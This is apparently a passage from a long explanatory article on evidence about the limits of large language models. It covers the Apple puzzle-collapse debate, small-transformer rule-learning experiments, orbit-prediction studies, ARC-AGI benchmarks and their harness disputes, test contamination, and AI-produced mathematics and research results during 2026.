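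*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. Listing a move takes about 10 tokens, so a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi solution needs about 82,000, more than the models could write. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple team counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures.

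Both criticisms were correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from a revised version. But the collapse begins at smaller sizes. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen accepts in a corrected reply that the models failed well before the token limit. He suggests instead that they chose to stop, and quotes one output that reads "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early cannot be the whole explanation either. A model that only stopped early would have made no illegal moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake in an eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40 of 255.

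*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated two of the puzzles. Models still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, but they solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions. The River Crossing result is less impressive than it sounds, because puzzles that large can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people, and then one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time.

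Part of the collapse may come from accumulating errors, as in LeCun's argument. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks but only 8% with eight. But a constant error rate does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks when it got through more than 100 moves with 10.

If small errors are the main problem, checking each move should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system called MAKER solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It asks an LLM for each move several times and accepts an answer once it leads by a set number of votes. Suppose each reply independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Without voting, a run would almost certainly fail within a few thousand moves. If an answer has to lead by three votes, a wrong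 one wins only about once in a billion moves. The researchers told the model which strategy to follow, so the result shows that the system can carry out a long plan but is little evidence of whether the model could have found one.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a calculus exam. The objection is fair if the question is what the model can do unaided, but an agent can run the program to solve the puzzle.

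Newer models still show the effect. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), an April study that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, describes a sharp collapse on Tower of Hanoi, which it attributes to compounding errors. The study predates GPT-6 Astra.

### A rule with one case missing

The Apple experiment cannot show why a model fails, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models trained on. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) avoids this problem by training tiny transformers from scratch. It tests whether a transformer can only interpolate, which means predicting new cases from their similarity to training examples.

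The networks had to predict how a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, changes from one step to the next. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells made up of itself and its two neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule, called XOR, is the parity problem for three bits. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray hid the answer to one of them by never scoring the network's predictions for it.

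Suppose that the hidden pattern is 111, for which the right answer is 1. The patterns most like it are 011, 101 and 110, which differ from it in one cell, and all of them give 0. The next closest, 001, 010 and 100, give 1, and the least similar, 000, gives 0. Now let each known pattern vote for its own answer, with a weight of w₁, w₂ or w₃ depending on whether it differs in one, two or three cells. The totals are

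votes for 0: 3w₁ + w₃  votes for 1: 3w₂.

Patterns that are more similar get at least as much weight as those that are less similar, so w₁ ≥ w₂, and the wrong answer always gets at least as many votes as the right one. Gray proves similar results for several standard statistical methods, which therefore score 0% on the hidden pattern.

A transformer can do better because the hidden answer affects later steps. The network predicts four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next. If it wrongly turns a 111 into a 0, training does not penalize that mistake, but it does penalize the errors the mistake causes in nearby cells at the following step. Gray checked that two steps of data are enough to work out the missing answer.

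The two-layer transformers recovered the missing answer in 47 of 60 long training runs, and the best reached 100% accuracy on the hidden pattern. Gray examined two of these models and found that they computed XOR. A random forest (a standard method that combines many decision trees) trained on the same data got every visible pattern right but under 1% of the hidden cases.

The result disproves the claim that transformers can only interpolate between the examples they are given, but it also shows that they tend to interpolate first. Only 8 of 80 shorter runs succeeded. Average accuracy on the hidden pattern in these runs was 10.6%, far below the 50% expected by chance, so the networks were mostly answering by similarity to the visible cases. Accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until the networks got about 85% of the visible cases right, and then rose sharply.

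Here "never seen" means only that the network was never shown the missing answer directly. A wrong guess raised the training error, so the network found the answer by fitting its data, as neural networks always do. A sceptic can object on these grounds, but scientists also infer unobservable things from their effects, and an interpolating method given the same data failed.

It is harder to say whether anything similar happens in LLMs, because ordinary LLM training does not work like Gray's method. That method relied on passing probabilities from each step to the next, so that a mistake at a later step could be used to correct an earlier prediction. With a related rule, all ten runs succeeded with this method, but only one did when the network rounded its predictions to 0 or 1, and none did when it predicted a single step.

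A second experiment was closer to ordinary training. A small transformer learned to identify pairs of operations on whole numbers and write them down, training on 48 of the 49 possible pairs. In the four cases that Gray analysed in detail, it was right on the missing pair between 28% and 73% of the time, while the best interpolating method reached 18%. But the network had seen each operation in other pairs, so it had to recombine familiar operations, which is easier than discovering a new one. As Gray says, his results show what the architecture allows, but not what any particular LLM does.

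### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits gets only as far as Kepler or all the way to Newton.

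Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further (fine-tuning) to predict the force on each planet. They reasoned that a model that already relied on Newton's law should need only a few examples, but its answers were poor. When they searched for formulas that fitted the answers, they found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they searched for formulas that fitted the answers of a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

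Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and a few of the forces, without saying that these were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were poor, although they could state Newton's law if asked. The test covered only five solar systems.

The researchers concluded that the orbit model relied on rules of thumb for each task instead of one general law. Two papers from February 2026 dispute how much the experiment shows.

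Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test destroyed what it was meant to measure. They repeated the experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged, and fitted a linear formula to estimate the force from its internal activity. In solar systems outside the training range, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After fine-tuning, the model's own answers had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and fine-tuning had weakened the network's record of speed and distance.

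This shows that the network contained information about force, but not that it used that information to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues had already warned that one can often read several different descriptions of the world from the same network. Developers also routinely fine-tune models, so if a little fine-tuning erases a model's knowledge of physics, that is a practical weakness regardless of what the model had learned before.

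*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause in how the model was trained. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The network therefore started with no information about which intervals were close together, and it never fully learned this. A circle in space became four blurred clusters in its internal representation, which made it hard to compute the distance that Newton's law requires.

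Liu's team gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the transformers to correct for such errors.

What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, and with only two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. The Keplerian version, which used 100 positions, made better long-range predictions because errors affected it less, so training a model only to predict orbits does little to favor Newton's method.

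This answer has two weaknesses. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, which a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know. Their simulated sun also always had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Even so, they showed that a transformer can represent the force accurately, and that the first experiment failed at least partly because of how its designers presented the data.

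### From one model to an architecture

To show that a failure comes from the architecture, researchers have to rule out other causes, such as the training data, the input format and the way the model chooses its words. In the orbit experiments, changing the input and the training changed what transformers learned about force. Apple's study tested models from three companies, so its results are less likely to be an accident of one company's training. But a small setting could still matter a lot. DeepSeek-R1 began to fail at Blocks World with 4 blocks when it always chose the most probable token, and with 30 when it sometimes chose others.

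Vafa's team also tested other designs, including older recurrent networks and a newer type called Mamba. On the board game Othello, all of them nearly always predicted legal moves, but none reliably used the board position when learning a new task. The weakness may therefore come from training networks to predict the next move, so replacing the transformer would not necessarily fix it.

Some older failures also turned out to be poor guides to later models. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems cut models' scores by up to 65%. Two years later GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest problems in FrontierMath. This shows that LLMs can get beyond school arithmetic, though irrelevant details may still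 sometimes mislead Astra.

Failures can still reveal something about how a model works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that required 31 moves but not a River Crossing puzzle that required 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing. If so, its ability depended more on familiarity than on the length of the solution, which would matter to anyone who wanted to use it for an unusual task.

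A success is weaker evidence about large models but stronger evidence about the architecture, because one transformer that learns a hidden rule shows that transformers can. It does not show how often they will, or how much data they would need outside a toy problem. Neither kind of result can measure general intelligence. Apple's puzzles came with all their rules, and Gray's networks learned a single rule from thousands of examples, whereas people often have to work out the rules from a few attempts.

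## Tests on unfamiliar tasks and the ARC-AGI record

AI researcher François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, has spent years designing tests in which the player must work out the rules. ARC Prize's argument that developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data comes from his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A program can beat every human at Go and still be unable to play draughts. Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into new skills. The test tasks therefore have to be new to both the system and its developers.

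This theory led to the prediction that, if training on text mainly gives an LLM patterns to recall and blend, a bigger model will do better on tasks that resemble its data but keep failing at simple new ones. Chollet blames the field's focus on scale for blurring the line between memorised skill and general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

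### The grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's tests, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every enclosed area with one colour, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language and no knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects and shapes. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

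GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a costly setting, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces.

Chollet called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase". He had been right that making models bigger would not be enough. But o3 was still an LLM, trained to reason at length before answering, so the limit he had identified applied to one way of using LLMs rather than to LLMs in general.

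ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public, but o3 got only 3%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. This gap also closed, with GPT-5.6 reaching 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reaching 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

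Chollet thinks companies achieved these scores partly by training models on similar puzzles. In a Fast Company interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he called the method "preemptive brute forcing". A company has a model invent puzzles like those in the test, solve them and check the answers, then trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few in the test are really unfamiliar to the model.

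The Foundation has one piece of direct evidence that models had trained on ARC material. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as colour 3, its number in ARC's files, although the prompt did not name the test or explain the numbering. This suggests that the model knew the format well, but it does not show that anyone had trained it on millions of imitations or that it had seen the private puzzles.

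A small model can also do surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard of the Foundation's annual competition. Nobody would call such a model generally intelligent, so a moderate score on these puzzles is poor evidence of general intelligence.

### Games without instructions

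ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then use this knowledge on harder levels that combine ideas from earlier ones.

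The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the other games in the test. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private": the Foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet. The last 55 are reserved for its competition.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is

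(*h* / *a*)²,

with *h* / *a* capped at 1.15 so that a lucky shortcut cannot distort the total. An AI that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third. The Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count.

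The baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. For each level, the baseline is roughly the median number of moves made by the people who finished it.

The slogan "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that at least some ordinary people can complete each game, not that a typical person completes them all. Someone who failed a few games would score well below 100%, and the baseline excludes everyone who gave up on a level. An AI that matches this baseline is therefore doing better than the average participant at the test centre.

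### The scores in 2026

The best model on ARC-AGI-3 in March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In a game with five levels, finishing only the introductory level at human speed is worth 6.7%, so the models of the time were failing at almost everything. The next generation scored no higher, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

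Scores then rose quickly, but the published figures come from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, which the Foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's own memory features to keep the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
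|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score for each release and does not say which harness was used. The scores for GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match those that ARC Prize or Faisal reports elsewhere for runs with the provider's harness. Fable 5.2's 97.7% almost certainly came from the provider's harness too, since Faisal reports 81.2% with the standard one.

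On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a very large improvement on the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news reports in September instead compared that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which, as Constantin points out, came from a different harness.

Because of the squared formula, a player who finished every level but needed a quarter more moves than the baseline would score 64%. Astra's 62.7% therefore also doesn't mean that it failed more than a third of the games.

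### Which harness is fair

The dispute began in July, when OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every move. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% using two memory settings of its own, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Opus 5. The comparison is probably invalid because OpenAI's score seems to come from the public games, which are easier. OpenAI said the two settings had tripled GPT-5.6's score, which fits the 13.3% it had scored on the public games but not its 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Opus 5's 30.2% is an official score, and the Foundation never bases official scores on the public games.

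Chollet largely accepted the complaint. He told OpenAI that a harness built for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, was not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. He acknowledged that companies with different settings would not compete on quite equal terms, but thought this was acceptable if the settings and costs were reported clearly. Since September the Foundation has published both kinds of score.

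ARC Prize still regards the standard harness as a meaningful test and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The argument is that an intelligent player should know what is worth writing down. But the people who set the baseline could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, whereas a model on the standard harness can't and has to rely on notes. The provider's harness therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people.

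The detailed results also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. Astra scored 96.7% on the provider's harness even with reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum reasoning. On the standard harness, it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward to the next move.

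The choice of harness matters less to the question of limits than the argument over it suggests. Even on the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months. On either harness, it was wrong to conclude from the March results that LLMs could not learn unfamiliar games.

### How the models played

The Foundation analysed 160 earlier games by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the models often identified what a key did without working out why it mattered. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth move that a key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key poured paint. It didn't work out that it should turn the container and then pour to copy the pattern in the corner, and it scored 0%. GPT-5.6 later completed the same game with OpenAI's memory settings.

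Both models also treated the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. Sometimes they passed a level by luck. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while playing as if clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

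Astra's symbolic notes, by contrast, were short and exact. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", records a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. Another gives the turn number, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and which way the player is facing. When researchers let Astra run code as well, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Human testers had no such tools, so those runs are not comparable with the baseline.

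On the provider's harness and without these tools, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. These results contradicted the Foundation's own prediction that even a model that could finish the games would need far more exploration than a person.

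Chollet had expected companies to beat ARC-AGI-3 the same way they beat ARC-AGI-2, but with more difficulty and at greater expense. He has since revised his view of the pace. In a statement that commenter mvkel copied to a Hacker News discussion, he recalled predicting that a leading model would master the test "in about a year", depending on how directly companies targeted it. Astra took about half that time, and he wrote that the speed of progress would surprise many people. He gave no date for AGI in the statement.

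#### Marcus's reading

Marcus sees Astra's symbolic notes as vindicating a long-standing view. That view makes two claims, and the evidence for each is different. The first is that a system needs explicit symbolic models of the world to reason well. The second is that neural networks will not achieve this by scaling, so engineers have to combine them with symbolic methods.

Another experiment supports the first part. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 scored 95.4% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% with the official one. Better memory probably accounts for some of the gain, but OpenAI's memory settings alone seem to have raised the score only to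 38.3%. Writing explicit rules therefore appears to help a lot, at least on the public games, which the harness builders could study.

The evidence gives less support to the second part of Marcus's claim. Astra invented its notation while playing, without instructions to do so in the Foundation's harness. OpenAI has not said that it built a special symbolic component into the model, though Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works. On present evidence, a trained network can produce the symbolic models that Marcus thought engineers would have to add.

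Marcus called his reaction "VERY tentative". He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer. He also mentioned his late-2024 bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage over ten tasks. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* lists them. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. ARC-AGI-3 is a simplified version of that task, since its games wait for the player to move and use only a coarse grid.

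### Contamination and private tests

A test score may be misleading if the model saw the questions or answers in training, a problem called contamination. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models repair real faults in open-source software. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. It also examined problems that models often failed and found that more than half had faulty checks, many of which rejected correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

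Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that no machine can match human intelligence, use the audit in their case against current systems. The audit is a good reason to distrust scores on SWE-bench Verified, but those scores could be too high because models memorised repairs or too low because of faulty checks. Discrediting a test also removes evidence that models have an ability without providing evidence that they lack it.

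Private tests guard well against simple memorisation, because a model cannot recall answers that were never published. The semi-private games are slightly less secure. Testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's servers, and the Foundation admits a small risk that they will leak. By November, OpenAI's servers had received these games in tests of several generations of models.

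The competition does not have this weakness, because entries run without internet access on games the entrants have never seen. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.6%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, built on an open-source LLM, that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents try out a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Nobody trained the model on the test games, so anything it learned about a particular game was kept in its text and files. Agents can evidently learn a lot by taking notes, at least over a few hours.

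Keeping games private does not stop a company from training on thousands of imitations, as Chollet thinks happened with the earlier puzzles. The Foundation tried to make this harder by publishing few games and giving the private ones different rules. It also aims to keep systems prepared specially for the test off its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. The competition entries make a leak an unlikely explanation for the overall rise in scores, but they don't rule out special preparation, because their makers did prepare for this kind of game.

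If a company did train Astra on imitation games, the result would be less impressive by Chollet's standard, but it would still have some value because the model had to work out new rules in each private game. It would be unclear how far that skill extends beyond small grid games.

### Why a perfect score is not AGI

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that mastering it would not prove AGI, so its refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent with its earlier position. The games are easier than most of life, partly because their rules and goals are fixed. Unlike someone running a business, a player also always gets a clear signal on completing a level and can stop to think without the situation changing.

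Counting moves also leaves out some kinds of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. The score also doesn't account for the vast amount of text a model reads in training. The designers tried to make that text useless by restricting the games to basic ideas about objects, space and motion, but a model can also learn general habits from text, such as how to test a hypothesis. Humans bring years of experience to the games too, but far less of that experience is in words.

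The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will concentrate on tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Critics may see this as moving the goalposts, and the Foundation itself describes the gap it measures as a "moving target". Companies took about five years to close the gap on ARC-AGI-1, 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3, so a low first score on the next version would be weak evidence of a lasting limit.

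## What deployed systems have done in mathematics, research and office work

Puzzles and games are proxies for the work that people want AI to do. By late 2026, AI systems had done enough of that work for their record to count as evidence. In mathematics, they solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades or longer. But in the same year, leading models failed to produce research that experts would accept, and none could do a small organisation's everyday work to its standards.

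### Points one unit apart

The run of mathematical results began in spring 2026 with the unit distance problem, as the mathematician Neil Saunders recounts in *AI agents threaten the whole field of mathematics* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026). In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*.

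Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. A step of length √65 can go 1 square across and 8 up, or 4 across and 7 up. Swapping the two numbers or reversing their signs gives 16 directions in all. If √65 squares make one unit, nearly every point in a large grid has 16 partners, for a total of about 8*n* pairs. A step of length √1105 has 32 directions. Larger grids have room for longer steps with more directions, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, at a rate of

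n^(1 + c / log log n),

where *c* is a constant. The extra exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could escape this. For any fixed ε > 0, however small, every arrangement would have fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs once *n* was large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exist for infinitely many values of *n*. These arrangements improve on the grid, which most mathematicians had expected to be essentially the best. The exact rate is still unknown, but Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984 that it cannot exceed a constant times n^(4/3).

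### The permanent

The model could refute Erdős's rule just by finding a family of arrangements that broke it. A result from November, by contrast, covers every possible method of doing a calculation.

It concerns the permanent and the determinant, two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column, and the determinant subtracts half of those products instead of adding them. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products, too many to add up one by one.

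The determinant can be computed quickly because it does not change when a multiple of one row is subtracted from another. One can therefore turn every entry below the diagonal into zero and then multiply the entries on the diagonal, which takes roughly 2,700 multiplications for the 20-row grid. The same subtraction changes the permanent, so this shortcut fails. The best general method known for the permanent takes about n × 2ⁿ steps for n rows, which is tens of millions for 20 rows and around 10³² for 100.

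In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, where VP contains the formulas for which a fixed power of *n* is enough, and VNP contains all of VP as well as the permanent. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the conjecture, both with versions for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

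### Counting the results

Famous successes could be lucky exceptions, so totals are better evidence. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the forum writer djbinder (2026), ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the second half of 2026, during a wave of solutions by AI systems or people with heavy help from AI. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

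The number of papers that mention a problem measures its fame better than its depth, so a problem with a catchy name may rank too high. But the same ranking applies to the earlier years, so it cannot explain the jump.

The figures do not suggest that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though a fast machine can try many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports almost the same share in the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, where 78 of the 372 problems (21%) ended in counterexamples.

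Leech and colleagues also give the number of attempts, which companies often leave out. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and included 372 in the release, so the model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which is normal for research mathematics. No human mathematician could solve hundreds of open problems across the whole subject, even with unlimited time, but the model would probably fail on any particular problem someone needed solved.

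### Recombination and creative leaps

LLMs probably built many of these proofs from known techniques. If sceptics mean this when they say that LLMs can only recombine their training data, the same is true of most human mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians keep reusing a few tricks. One of his own is to replace a curved space with a certain object from ergodic theory. OpenAI's model used this trick, along with two papers that relied on it, to solve two unrelated problems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

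The claim is more interesting if it means LLMs can only produce output close to their training data. An "open" problem sometimes has a forgotten solution in an old journal, which a model could look up or reproduce from training. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website of Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these changes only recorded solutions from years before. But the unit distance conjecture had no earlier published disproof for a model to find. If recombination can settle a question that experts failed to settle in 80 years, calling it "only" recombination does not identify a limit.

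A paper on prime numbers from the October release shows how much can be proved by combining existing methods in a new way. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs for which it equals zero, determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, with real parts between 0 and 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, their real parts are all 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8), or 10¹⁴ when *x* is 10¹⁶. The 199-page proof contains a new sieve (a method of estimating how many numbers survive a filter), but Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

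Six weeks later the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof cuts the possible error for the same *x* to roughly 10⁸.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that LLMs cannot make creative leaps. The mathematical record is evidence against this if a leap means connecting distant ideas or abandoning the usual approach. In the October release, the model abandoned the usual approach to the question of whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had tried and failed to define the whole numbers inside the fractions with a particular kind of formula, and the model's proof avoids that step. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he credits the papers with "clever new ideas" that people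 could put to new uses if they understood them.

Zahavy's argument is stronger if a leap means finding a new question or concept. People posed all of these problems. Bernhard Riemann came up with his own conjecture while studying the zeta function. He noticed that its zeros controlled the primes and guessed where they lay, and that guess has guided number theory ever since. Proving someone else's conjecture does not show whether a system could have made it, and OpenAI asked its model for solutions, not for good questions. Studies of open-ended research are a better test of that ability.

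### Research without a set answer

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents with what they call shadow evaluation. They gave a well-resourced agent the central question of a strong research paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not have seen the answer, and had the paper's original authors judge the result. The method also avoids the problems of sending AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers are overworked and erratic and outsiders never learn how many rejections came before an acceptance.

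The agents did all the engineering for two such questions, but the original authors rejected both papers. Two cases are a small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge a different answer harshly. But the agents were able to write the code and run the experiments, so their weakness was in deciding what to investigate and interpreting the results.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval removes most of the personal judgement, because it compares agents with a human invention by a measured score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the design. The human invention, which its inventors presented in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), improves on reinforcement learning from a single score by letting the model also learn from text, such as the error message that explains why its program crashed. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol,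 neither of which had seen the paper, a strong existing method as a baseline. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent something better, with no access to the internet. Epoch measured success as

(agent's score − baseline score) / (human method's score − baseline score).

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% by a generous count, but its method slowed training, and at equal training times it reached 15%. Owen and Bye think even this small gain came from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 reached 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

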